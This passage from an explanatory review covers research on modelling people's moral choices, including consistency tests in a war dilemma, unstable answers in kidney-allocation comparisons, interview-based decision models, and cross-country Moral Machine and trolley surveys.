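Most participants (71%) chose a compromise in at least one of their two versions. This is a problem for an additive model that only counts lives. Suppose a civilian's life has a weight of 0.61 and a soldier's 0.39. If each civilian death saves 1.5 soldiers, those soldiers are worth 0.585, so the model predicts sparing every civilian. If it saves two soldiers, they are worth 0.78, so the model predicts sacrificing every civilian. It would predict a compromise only if the two sides were exactly equal.

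Guzmán and colleagues fitted a more flexible score to the average answers. With one of its parameters rounded to 2 (the fitted values were between 1.88 and 1.99), it becomes:

score = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

Here c and s are the numbers of civilians and soldiers who survive, and α is the weight on civilians. Because of the square roots, each additional life saved in a group adds less to the score than the one before, so saving some of each group can score higher than saving all of one. In the basic version, α was 0.61. In the scenario with 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians at risk, the score is highest when about 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers survive, an outcome that was one of the options.

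The weight on civilians rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. A model with fixed weights on civilians and soldiers would not capture these changes unless it included a feature for whether the people at risk had accepted the war.

Guzmán and colleagues use the term "rightness function" for a score that ranks the options, whereas Dietrich and List's rightness functions only separate permissible options from impermissible ones. Leda Cosmides, one of Guzmán's colleagues, explains in Estrada (2022), *The World According to GARP*, that Guzmán and colleagues' score represents a person's own preferences, meaning how their mind weighs competing moral goods.

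To find out whether individuals had such scores, the researchers counted each participant's GARP violations, which could reach 152 over the 21 scenarios. They compared the participants with simulated ones. These are the results for the basic version:

| Group | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
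| Simulated: consistent except for one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: each answer copied from a random participant | About 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: random answers | About 0% | 1% | 61 |

In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of participants had no violations. The simulated people who copied participants' answers responded to the costs just as participants did on average, so responding sensibly to costs is not enough to pass the test.

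The test is most informative for participants who compromised, because anyone who always picks the same extreme passes automatically. Guzmán and colleagues mention an earlier GARP study in which economists did this to avoid "embarrassing" violations.

They conclude that an unconscious process weighs the two values and picks the option with the highest score. They argue that conscious reasoning couldn't produce consistent compromises, because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. But a person could follow a simple rule that requires remembering very little, such as always sparing half of the civilians and saving half of the soldiers. This rule leads to the same choices as maximising c × s, so a person who follows it passes GARP when those options are available. Participants can't all have followed it, because on average they saved a larger share of the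 soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Still, a person can pass GARP without calculating a score, because passing shows only that a score could describe their choices.

### Greene's objection

The war dilemma also tested the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, calls it perhaps the most influential to come out of research on sacrificial dilemmas. According to the theory, the thought of harming an innocent person triggers an emotional alarm, while slower reasoning weighs the harms and benefits. Fiery Cushman and Greene had suggested that the alarm's command is non-negotiable, though they admitted this was speculative and called for a test.

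Among participants who compromised in a given version, 85% did so at least three times, and they chose a compromise in 58% of the scenarios that offered one. If they had treated the command not to kill civilians as absolute, compromises should have been rare mistakes, because killing half as many civilians still breaks it.

In *The dual-process theory of moral judgment…*, Greene (2023) replies that his theory leaves room for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that he overlooks their central finding that the compromises were consistent as well as common. They report that Greene cites a 2014 paper in which the mind integrates emotional reactions with utilitarian assessments, but object that this paper never discusses compromises, doesn't predict how many civilians people would sacrifice, and describes no process that would keep a series of compromises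 consistent.

The experiment is strong evidence against an absolute emotional veto but weaker evidence against the 2014 version. Judgements could also pass GARP if the mind combines the alarm and the cost–benefit assessment into one score, using the same weights every time. That theory would need to specify how the mind combines them, but a preference model could describe the resulting choices either way.

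### When an inferior option changes the choice

In the war dilemma, saving more soldiers always meant sparing fewer civilians, so every option had something in its favour. In other areas, from gambling to shopping, adding an option that is plainly worse than one of the others can make the better one more popular. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. *Ethical choice reversals* (Hao and Lewis, 2024) looked for it in moral choices.

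In their first moral experiment, 51 students at the University of Michigan answered questions about which rescue plan to choose after a natural disaster. In one question about a hurricane, plan A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people and plan B a 30% chance of saving 33. On average the plans save almost the same number, 10 and 9.9. The question has two versions with different third plans, one worse than A (a 40% chance of saving 22 people) and the other worse than B (a 25% chance of saving 33). Each student saw ten such pairs of questions in random order.

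Most students chose the same plan in both questions of a pair. In about 10% to 15% of pairs, they chose A when the third plan was worse than A, and B when it was worse than B. If students switched at random, the opposite switch would be just as common. But when the third plan was worse in one respect, as in the hurricane question, 84% of the switches between A and B went in the direction of the attraction effect. When the third plan was worse than both A and B, only 33% did.

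No fixed scores for A and B can explain this, because the inferior plan changes neither the number of people A and B would save nor their chances. The polite guest who avoids the biggest piece of cake can explain why the choice depends on the other pieces, but it is hard to see what moral reason a student could give for choosing B because someone had proposed a worse version of it.

Hao and Lewis acknowledge that the students may have treated the question as a numerical gamble. In two further sets of experiments, they used choices such as which prisoner to release, given the victim's age and the motive for the crime. The effect appeared there too, but its size varied between scenarios, partly because participants disagreed about which options were inferior. If a participant thinks stealing for a sick parent is no better than stealing to pay a gambling debt, an option the researchers designed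 to be worse may not be worse for that participant.

The kidney studies can't detect the attraction effect because a pairwise comparison has no third option. In a hospital with a list of ten patients, doctors' choices between the top two might depend on who is third.

### Asking the same question again

Boerstler and colleagues invited online participants to up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of kidney patients. Six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers varied the order of the features and which patient was on the left to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed 19 participants in one study and 52 in a second, slightly more complicated one.

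One of the repeated pairs in the second study divided participants almost evenly:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Hours of work a week afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants chose A 53% of the time. Response instability, or how often a person departs from their own usual answer, averaged about 14% for this pair. It was 12% and 14% for the other two controversial pairs, but no more than 1% for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

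Neither misclicks nor haste seems to be the main reason people changed their answers. After each choice, participants saw a window for confirming which patient would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2% of the time. For the pair above, they took 9.1 seconds on average when they gave their usual answer and 13.7 seconds when they departed from it. They also changed their answers more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

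The Bradley–Terry rule predicts that a person whose weights never change will still sometimes answer the same question differently. Someone whose scores for two patients differ by 1.8 will choose the lower-scoring one about 14% of the time. Unstable answers to close calls are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that a person's weights have changed.

Boerstler and colleagues also measured model instability by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models fitted to the same person's answers in two sessions made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs, only a little more than the 73.4% for models fitted to different people.

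Part of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to just 60 answers. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who always followed the same strict rule, starting with whoever had waited longest. Models from different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs for these simulated people, 9 percentage points more than for real people. The researchers take this gap as evidence that participants changed how they decided. But the simulated people never made a mistake, and real people with fixed weights and some random wavering would also have produced less similar models. A better comparison would simulate people who waver.

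### Four types of participant

Keswani and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people and eight features. They report results for the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Six pairs of patients appeared twice among the 60 comparisons in every session. In two of these pairs, one feature favoured one patient and the other seven favoured the other. The remaining four pairs were harder, with either two or four features favouring each patient.

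Average response instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was higher for harder pairs. Participants saw each pair six to ten times, and instability is the share of those times that they departed from their more frequent answer. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 34% to 38%, rather than 50%, because whichever answer came up more often would count as their usual one. An instability of 20% is therefore more than halfway to the level expected from random answers.

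Other studies measure how often people change their answer between two occasions, which isn't directly comparable to how often a person departs from their usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research on sacrificial dilemmas in which 8% to 20% of people changed their answer. If a person departs from their usual answer at random 14% of the time, two of their answers will disagree 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

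Keswani and colleagues corrected their measure of model instability for chance agreement. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Stability tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then sorted participants into four types by splitting each measure at its median.

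| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | Participants | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then simplified |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on many features and changed their importance |

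Splitting participants at the median always classifies about half of them as unstable on each measure, however stable they all are. The types are therefore useful for comparing people within this sample, but not for estimating how common unstable people are in general.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Instability limits how accurately a model can predict a person's choices. If people depart from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, a model that always predicts each person's usual answer will be right 80% to 94% of the time. No model that gives one fixed answer per person to each pair can do better, however many features it uses. A more accurate model would have to predict when a person will depart from their usual answer, for example from their tiredness or the previous question.

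The ceiling applies only to the repeated pairs, most of which the researchers made difficult. It will be higher for a random set of questions that includes many easy ones. Where the ceiling is 84%, though, a model with 80% held-out accuracy is close to the best possible, and a more complicated model could add at most four percentage points.

Keswani and colleagues found that predictions were worse for less stable people. They trained a small neural network on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, models trained on one session also tended to become less accurate over time, which random variation in their answers alone would not cause.

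The researchers also trained a single language model, GPT-2, on half of everyone's pooled answers. It made more errors than the individual networks for all four types of participant. Its performance differed by only 5 points between the most and least stable groups, a smaller gap than for the individual networks. A pooled model will keep mispredicting a person whose answers are predictable but differ from the average. The comparison supports using each person's own answers, but it doesn't show that language models are bad at using them, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards.

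Boerstler and colleagues point out that the hardest questions are the most useful for learning how much weight a person gives each factor. If one patient has the stronger claim on every factor, the person's choice reveals almost nothing about how they trade years of life against dependents. Close calls reveal more, but people are most likely to change their answers to them. Asking the same close call several times is one solution, though it leaves time for fewer different questions.

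### Letting people decline to choose

Some unstable answers may come from people who would rather not have answered. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney. The first group, of 60 people, had to choose a patient. The second, of 62, could also answer "flip a coin", and did so 30% of the time.

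| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Allowed the coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

McElfresh and colleagues statistically rejected two ways of predicting forced choices from the answers of people who could also choose to flip a coin. The first method divides the 275 coin answers equally between the patients, because researchers often assume that undecided people find the options equal and would choose at random if they had to. This gives the more popular patient 77% of the answers, but that patient got 83% from the people who had to choose. The second method discards the coin answers and gives 89%.

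If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the 275 coin answers would have had to go to the more popular patient to match the forced group. Many people who chose the coin apparently leaned towards one patient. Some may have been reluctant to decide who lives. Others may have thought that a lottery was the fair way to allocate the kidney, which is itself a moral view.

McElfresh and colleagues wrote down several models of indecision. In one, people are undecided when the scores are too close. In another, they are undecided when neither option is good enough, and in a third, when neither option is better in every respect. Each model gives the undecided answer a score of its own. For the version about close scores, with a difference d between patients A and B and a threshold λ, the probability of being undecided is:

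P(undecided) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^(−d))

In the earlier kidney example, Person 2 scored patient B 0.9 above patient A. Under this formula, with a threshold of 1, Person 2 is undecided 49% of the time, chooses B 44% of the time, and chooses A 7% of the time.

Suppose that Person 2 has to choose. They will pick B 68% of the time if they mentally toss a coin whenever they are undecided, but 86% of the time if they think again until one patient seems better. Fitting a standard Bradley–Terry model would give much stronger weights in the second case, even though the preferences are the same. With an undecided option, the researcher doesn't have to guess which method Person 2 used.

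### Noise or a change of mind

Response instability does not depend on the order of the answers. Suppose two people see the same pair six times. One answers A, B, A, A, B, A and the other answers A, A, A, A, B, B. Both depart from their usual answer a third of the time. The first person seems to find the choice close. The second may have changed their mind after the fourth answer, in which case their last two answers would not be errors.

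A lasting change in one direction is better evidence of a new view than switching back and forth, especially if answers to related questions also change. If the second person has decided that past crimes shouldn't count, their answers to other pairs with a criminal record should change at about the same time. But a steady trend can have more than one explanation. Participants in two of Keswani and colleagues' groups relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, or worked out what mattered to them. The researchers argue that a model should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that reflect a clearer sense of what matters, and they conclude that choices alone can't distinguish the two.

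Asking for reasons can help, since people sometimes revise their view of a feature while explaining it, as four participants did in the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). A researcher could also show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. If someone chooses the later answer because they hadn't thought about the children before, that is a reason to update the model. A person who can't choose between the answers probably never had a settled preference, and a model that gives each patient about a 50% chance of being chosen describes that person correctly.

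When people really have changed their minds, a model fitted to all their answers may produce weights they never held. Using only the latest answers avoids this problem but discards most of the data, and it assumes that the latest view is the one the person would endorse on reflection.

### How consistent people can give unstable answers

About three quarters of Guzmán and colleagues' participants never violated GARP, while nearly all of Boerstler and colleagues' participants changed some answers. One reason for this difference is that many mistakes don't violate GARP, so the test can miss a moderate amount of wavering. Among simulated people who made one random mistake in 21 answers, an error rate of about 5%, 39% had no violations.

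The tasks also differ in difficulty. The war dilemma involves two numbers, and in most scenarios a participant whose weights shift slightly can move to a slightly different compromise. A kidney comparison involves eight features and has no such intermediate answer, so a tiny shift in weights can reverse a close call. The researchers chose some of the repeated pairs because they were close.

The biggest difference between consistency and stability is time. GARP tests whether one score fits a set of answers, and participants in the war dilemma gave all of theirs in about 15 minutes. Someone could favour civilians on Monday and soldiers on Friday and pass the test on both days. Guzmán and colleagues in fact believe that the mind builds a temporary score for each situation and then discards it. Giving the same people the war dilemma again a week later would show whether the score that fits their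 first answers also fits their second.

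## Interviews about how people decide, and models built from them

Choices alone don't reveal how a person decides, so *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 adults in the United States. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. They said which patient characteristics should and should not count, then explained their choices in three pairwise comparisons.

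The researchers tailored one pair of patients to each person, using two features that the person had called relevant and that favoured different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, in which people had often changed their answers to them. The interviewees also disagreed about these two pairs, splitting 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

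### What the interviewees did with the features

Ten of the 20 participants treated features in ways that one weight per unit can't represent, such as using thresholds. Three cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One of them compared one child losing a parent with two children losing a parent and said, "I think the suffering is enormous in both situations."

Four people, including the one just quoted, ignored waiting time unless it was around five years or more. This threshold came partly from the interviewers, who had told everyone that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average.

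Seven people ignored a feature when the two patients differed little on it. One of them ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by years of life instead. For two others, whether a patient's children mattered depended on the age of the children or of the patient.

When a choice was hard, eight people decided using a single feature, though not always the same one. In one pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One interviewee chose B for the extra years. Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out and chose A, who had waited longer. Four people gave the patients points instead, and some of them gave more important features extra weight.

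Four interviewees changed their minds about a feature while explaining it. One of them first dismissed working hours after the transplant, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Six interviewees were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. This may help explain why people answer the same question differently when it is repeated, because someone who fills in the missing details differently on another day can choose differently without any change in values.

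The researchers also described five decision strategies and asked participants how well each matched their own. Most chose the strategy of giving each feature a priority weight and then adding or comparing the weights. This seems to favour the additive model, but participants could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Many also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

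Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One worried about AI systems because "they don't think like a human. They don't think like me".

### The same answers by a different route

That worry is about how a model reaches its answers, which can be wrong even when the answers are right. Suppose someone gives a patient 0.8 points for having any children, however many. A researcher asks this person to choose between pairs of patients who have zero, one or two children and are otherwise alike, with every pairing equally common. The best-fitting additive model gives each child a weight of about 0.4. This misdescribes the person's rule, but no model could have higher held-out accuracy on these pairs. The additive model correctly predicts that the person will usually choose a parent over a non-parent, and no model can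 do better than chance when one patient has one child and the other has two, because the person chooses between them at random.

The mistake matters once a patient has four children. The additive model gives a patient 1.6 for having four children and 0.4 for having one, while the person treats the two patients alike. In the table, both the model and the person give each year of life a weight of 0.1.

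| First patient | Second patient | Chance of choosing the first: additive model | Chance of choosing the first: the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child | No children | 60% | 69% |
| Two children | No children | 69% | 69% |
| Four children | One child | 77% | 50% |
| One child, five more years of life | Four children | 33% | 62% |

The last pair is the best test, because the person favours one patient and the model predicts the other. About 20 answers to it would usually be enough to tell the two rules apart, compared with more than 200 for the first pair. A random set of questions may contain few pairs like the last one, so the researcher has to suspect a threshold before looking for it.

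How a model reaches its decisions may also affect whether people trust it. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 people in the United States to choose between three imaginary AI systems of equal accuracy. One couldn't explain its decisions. The other two explained theirs accurately, but one reasoned in an unfamiliar way and the other reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. A clear majority preferred the humanlike system in 5 of 16 areas, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation and bail.

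The wording may have contributed to this result, since the second system was described as having reasoning that could feel "foreign". A thoughtful, informed person may also reason quite differently from the respondent. In separate questions about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, though, over a quarter of respondents said it was essential that an AI decide much as they would with enough time and information.

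Critics reply that trust should depend on how well a system performs. People can judge weather forecasts this way by comparing them with the weather, but kidney allocation has no established set of correct answers. A person who wants to check a model beyond the cases they have already judged therefore needs to know how it uses the features.

### Editing the features, then combining them

Cousins and colleagues built the interviewees' rules of thumb into a two-stage model, which edits the features and then combines them. An editing rule can ignore a feature, reduce it to a threshold, such as whether someone has any dependents, or rescale it, for instance so that each extra year of life counts for less than the one before. The outcome can depend on how the model combines the edited features.

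Suppose a person is comparing two patients. Patient A has a dependent, would gain 10 years of life and has waited five years, while patient B has no dependents, would gain 20 years and has waited three. The person considers only whether each patient has any dependents and whether each has waited at least five years, but uses the years of life gained as given.

| How the person combines the edited features | Result |
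|---|---|
| Counting the features that favour each patient | A, by two to one |
| Going by the most prominent feature, here years of life | B |
| Bradley–Terry rule, with 0.8 for dependents, 0.4 for a long wait and 0.1 per year of life | A scores 2.2 and B scores 2.0, so A has a 55% chance |

Cousins and colleagues also derive a family of two-stage models from axioms, which are conditions on the probability of choosing one option over another.

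| Axiom | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Complementarity | The order in which the patients appear makes no difference. |
| Weak transitivity | The probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the one for A against C. |
| Codomain span | For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible rival who would produce that probability. |
| Noninteractive compositionality | The effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both. |
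| Conditionally interactive compositionality | The same holds, except that a few chosen features may alter how the others count. |

Under the first three axioms, every patient has a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability. Adding the fourth makes the score a sum of separately edited features. Replacing the fourth with the fifth lets the editing of each feature depend on the others, so years of life might count only for patients without dependents. The ordinary additive model follows from the first four axioms if every unit of a feature also counts equally.

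Some of the interviewees' rules don't fit this family of models. The models edit each patient's features separately, so they can't exactly represent people who ignore small differences. If a model treats waits of zero and two years as equal, and waits of two and four years as equal, it must also treat zero and four as equal. But someone who ignores a two-year difference may still care about a four-year one. Rules that count how many features each patient is ahead on cause a similar problem, because being ahead by two dependents earns the same point as being ahead by one.

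### Accuracy on kidney decisions

Cousins and colleagues tested their model on Boerstler and colleagues' data, using 15 participants from one study and 40 from the other, with more than 300 answers each on average. They left out the repeated pairs. For each person, they made 20 random splits of the answers, each time fitting the models to 70% and predicting the remaining 30%. They also simulated five people who followed rules of thumb like those in the interviews.

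| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, probabilistic version | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Additive (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree (a chain of if–then questions) | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model was clearly better than decision trees but only about as good as the additive model. This could mean that most participants did roughly add up the features. But the data were also poorly suited to finding thresholds. Most features took only three values, such as zero, one or two dependents, and a straight line can closely imitate a threshold over so short a range, as the children example shows.

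The two-stage model's main advantage is therefore that it describes a person's rule. For one participant, the model gave the first dependent much more weight than the second, and counted years of life only when the patient had no dependents. It predicted this person's answers 78% of the time, against 76% for the additive model. The rule is a plausible account of how the participant decided, but Cousins and colleagues had only the choices and couldn't ask the participant about them.

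In the simulations, the researchers knew the true rules, so they could check whether the model recovered them. One simulated person gave a patient one point for having any dependents and another point for waiting more than six years, and the model recovered both thresholds. It beat the additive model and the neural network for four of the five simulated people, all except the one who simply counted how many features favoured each patient. These tests show that the method can find such rules where they exist, but not how many real people use them.

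### Do people know how they decide?

The interviews are useful for modelling only if people's explanations are roughly true. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have limited access to the causes of their judgements and explain them using general theories about why people do things. Such explanations are accurate when the theory happens to be right, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises their view. A person may also know what they considered without knowing how it affected the decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) connects this distinction with Ericsson and Simon's research on verbal reports. For example, an interviewee could truthfully say that they thought about the children but be wrong that this determined their decision.

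People can even defend moral views they have just rejected. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in Sweden a paper survey on moral principles or current controversies. A hidden slip of paper reversed the meaning of two statements before participants explained their ratings. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

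The kidney interviews were less vulnerable to this. Participants gave their reasons while the patients' details were in front of them, and nobody misled them about what they had chosen. But a person can pick a patient on impulse and then find a respectable reason, and the transcript might look the same as if the reason had led to the choice.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately people report the way they make choices. Participants in the United States made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as deciding by one attribute alone. The researchers compared these reports with models fitted to the choices. The average correlation between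 a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly identified their whole method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

People judged their own weights better than paid observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't merely inferring the weights from their own behaviour. Some evidence also comes from a trust game, a task closer to morality. In *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, researchers fitted a model to players' decisions and used it to sort them into four groups. The groups described their own strategies differently, largely as the model predicted.

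These results support asking people about their reasons, but also suggest caution about what to ask. Morris and colleagues' participants knew how much weight they gave each factor better than they knew their method of deciding, and the method is what researchers most need to learn from interviews to build a two-stage model. People may also be less candid about who should get a kidney than about what kind of kitchen they prefer. Someone who gives obese patients lower priority out of distaste has a motive to call it a medical judgement, or not to notice the distaste.

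A stated rule is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test with further choices. If an interviewee claims to care only whether a patient has children, the researcher can ask them to choose between a patient with four children and a patient with one child but five more years of life. Keswani and colleagues suggest tests like this, and also suggest hiding the patients' details and recording which details a person uncovers first. They propose that if the choices contradict the stated rule, researchers show the person the conflict and ask whether to change the model or the decision.

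### One country

All 20 interviewees lived in the United States. Only four were men, and on average the group was socially liberal. A sample this small can show that some people use thresholds and counting, but not how common this is, even among Americans. People elsewhere may consider different features relevant and may also go about the decision differently.

*Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,517 adults in 12 countries, including two Indigenous communities in the Amazon. Participants considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to help a neighbour prepare a field when doing so would hurt their own harvest. They chose among following a gut feeling, thinking it through alone, taking friends' advice and following the most common advice from strangers. In every society, people most commonly preferred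 to decide for themselves, by intuition or deliberation, but this preference was weaker where people saw themselves as more closely bound to others.

So a model of one person deciding alone can also suit people outside the United States. But the survey didn't examine how people combine features, and interviews like those in the kidney study would be needed in other countries to learn whether people there use the same shortcuts. Those interviews would also need to allow for people who would rather consult someone else, because a person who takes friends' advice about a kidney may have no settled weights of their own to model.

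## Large online surveys of moral choices across countries

Online surveys can reach people almost everywhere, while interviewing people in a hundred countries would be very expensive. Most participants answer only a few questions, so these surveys give precise averages for large groups but little information about any one person.

### Average effects on the Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues launched the Moral Machine in June 2016. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. Participants saw the question "What should the self-driving car do?" This sounds like a request for a moral judgement, but the researchers also describe the task as clicking on the preferable outcome.

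The researchers summarised the answers by calculating an average effect for each feature (the average marginal component effect). For age, this was how often visitors spared young characters minus how often they spared elderly ones, averaged over everything else that varied, and it came to 0.49. When the young are on one side and the elderly on the other, the two frequencies add up to 100%, so visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the elderly about 25.5%. Because the program chose at random which group would die if the car stayed on course, a dislike of swerving worked in favour of the young as often as against them.

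Visitors' three strongest preferences were for sparing the young over the old, humans over pets, and more lives over fewer. They had only weak preferences for staying on course and for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The four characters they spared most often were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They spared a lone girl 15 percentage points more often than a lone adult.

An average effect is different from a person's weight. Three very different populations could produce the same 0.49:

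| How people answer | Average effect of age |
|---|---|
| Everyone spares the young 74.5% of the time | 0.49 |
| 74.5% of people always spare the young, and 25.5% always spare the elderly | 0.49 |
| 49% of people always spare the young, and 51% ignore age | 0.49 |

Models fitted to individuals would differ greatly across these three populations. In the third, most people would give age zero weight, even though the population as a whole strongly favours the young.

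### Groups of people and groups of countries

A survey about age, sex, education, income, politics and religion drew answers from 492,921 visitors. Awad and colleagues found that none of these characteristics had a sizeable influence on any of the nine preferences they measured. They also split the visitors into two groups by each characteristic, for example into men and women, and every group leaned the same way as the full sample. Both men and women spared women more often than they spared men, though the preference was stronger among women.

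Many individuals may still lean the other way. In the second population in the table, a quarter of people always spare the elderly. If they are spread evenly across demographic groups, such as men and women or rich and poor, every group will still favour the young. The finding shows that these six characteristics are poor predictors of someone's preferences, which is a reason to ask the person directly.

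To compare countries, the researchers calculated the nine effects separately for each of 130 countries. They rescaled each effect so that countries varied equally on all nine. A program then merged the most similar countries into groups, and the most similar groups into larger ones, at each step keeping the differences within groups as small as possible. Three large clusters emerged:

- A Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
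- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- A Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some countries and territories with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. All three clusters had about the same preference for sparing pedestrians who crossed legally. Translation doesn't seem to explain the clusters, because they also appeared among visitors who relied on the pictures and never opened the written descriptions.

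The clusters are easy to overinterpret. Rescaling gives every feature equal influence, whether countries nearly agree on it or differ widely, so two clusters can be far apart on the chart but close in actual percentages. Sample sizes also ranged from barely 100 respondents in some countries to 448,125 in the largest.

Awad and colleagues also found that respondents in countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. Those in more economically unequal countries showed a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters. In more individualistic countries, respondents put more weight on the number of lives and on sparing the young. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its respondents' choices differed from Americans', with a correlation of 0.49.

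The correlations in these comparisons ranged from 0.29 to 0.50, and even the strongest accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how countries rank. The researchers don't claim to have found causes, and a pattern among countries may not hold among the people within them. For example, people in individualistic countries may, on average, care more about how many lives are saved, even if individualistic Germans care no more about this than other Germans do.

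### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The same website had a "Classic" mode with three trolley problems. Switch involves diverting the trolley from five workers to one, and Footbridge involves pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. Loop resembles Switch, except that the one worker's body stops the trolley from reaching the five. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed responses from 70,000 participants who had answered all three, with at least 200 from each country.

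Averaged over countries, 81% of participants would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The gap between Switch and Loop was similar in the countries with large samples, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied widely. The researchers conclude that basic features of human thinking probably explain the order, and that culture strongly influences how people respond to Footbridge.

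The percentages can fall in the same order in every country even if most people don't follow that order individually. Suppose a country's results exactly match the average, and everyone who would sacrifice the man in Footbridge would also do so in Loop and Switch.

| Would sacrifice one person in | Share of people |
|---|---|
| All three cases | 51% |
| Switch and Loop only | 21% |
| Switch only | 9% |
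| None | 19% |

In that country, 70% of people give the same answer to all three questions, so the pattern comes entirely from the other 30%, whose answers vary between questions. A model of someone in the majority would not need a feature that distinguishes pushing a man from diverting a trolley.

To explain differences between countries, Awad and colleagues looked at relational mobility, or how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Earlier research had found that people have less trust in someone who endorses sacrificing one person to save several. Losing friends' trust is worse where new friends are hard to find, so people in such places may avoid endorsing the sacrifice, or even considering it acceptable. Among the 23 countries with data, relational mobility had correlations of 0.67 with endorsing sacrifice in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge.

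This account is plausible, but most of the relationship came from Asian countries, and the width of the confidence intervals implies that there were only about six of them. Those six countries differ from one another in many other ways. Researchers had also shown the loss of trust only in Western societies, where relational mobility is high. If the account is right, a low weight on the number of lives in a model may partly reflect people's caution about their reputations.

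Earlier comparisons of the United States with China or Japan exaggerated the difference between East and West. In the study, Americans were among the Western respondents most willing to sacrifice one person, and Chinese and Japanese respondents were among the least willing in Asia.

### Personal force in 45 countries

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated two American experiments by Joshua Greene's group, this time with 27,502 people in 45 countries. The first tested whether people object more to a killing that takes personal force, such as a push. The second tested whether force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving other people rather than a side effect. Participants rated how acceptable the killing was on a scale from 1 to 9.

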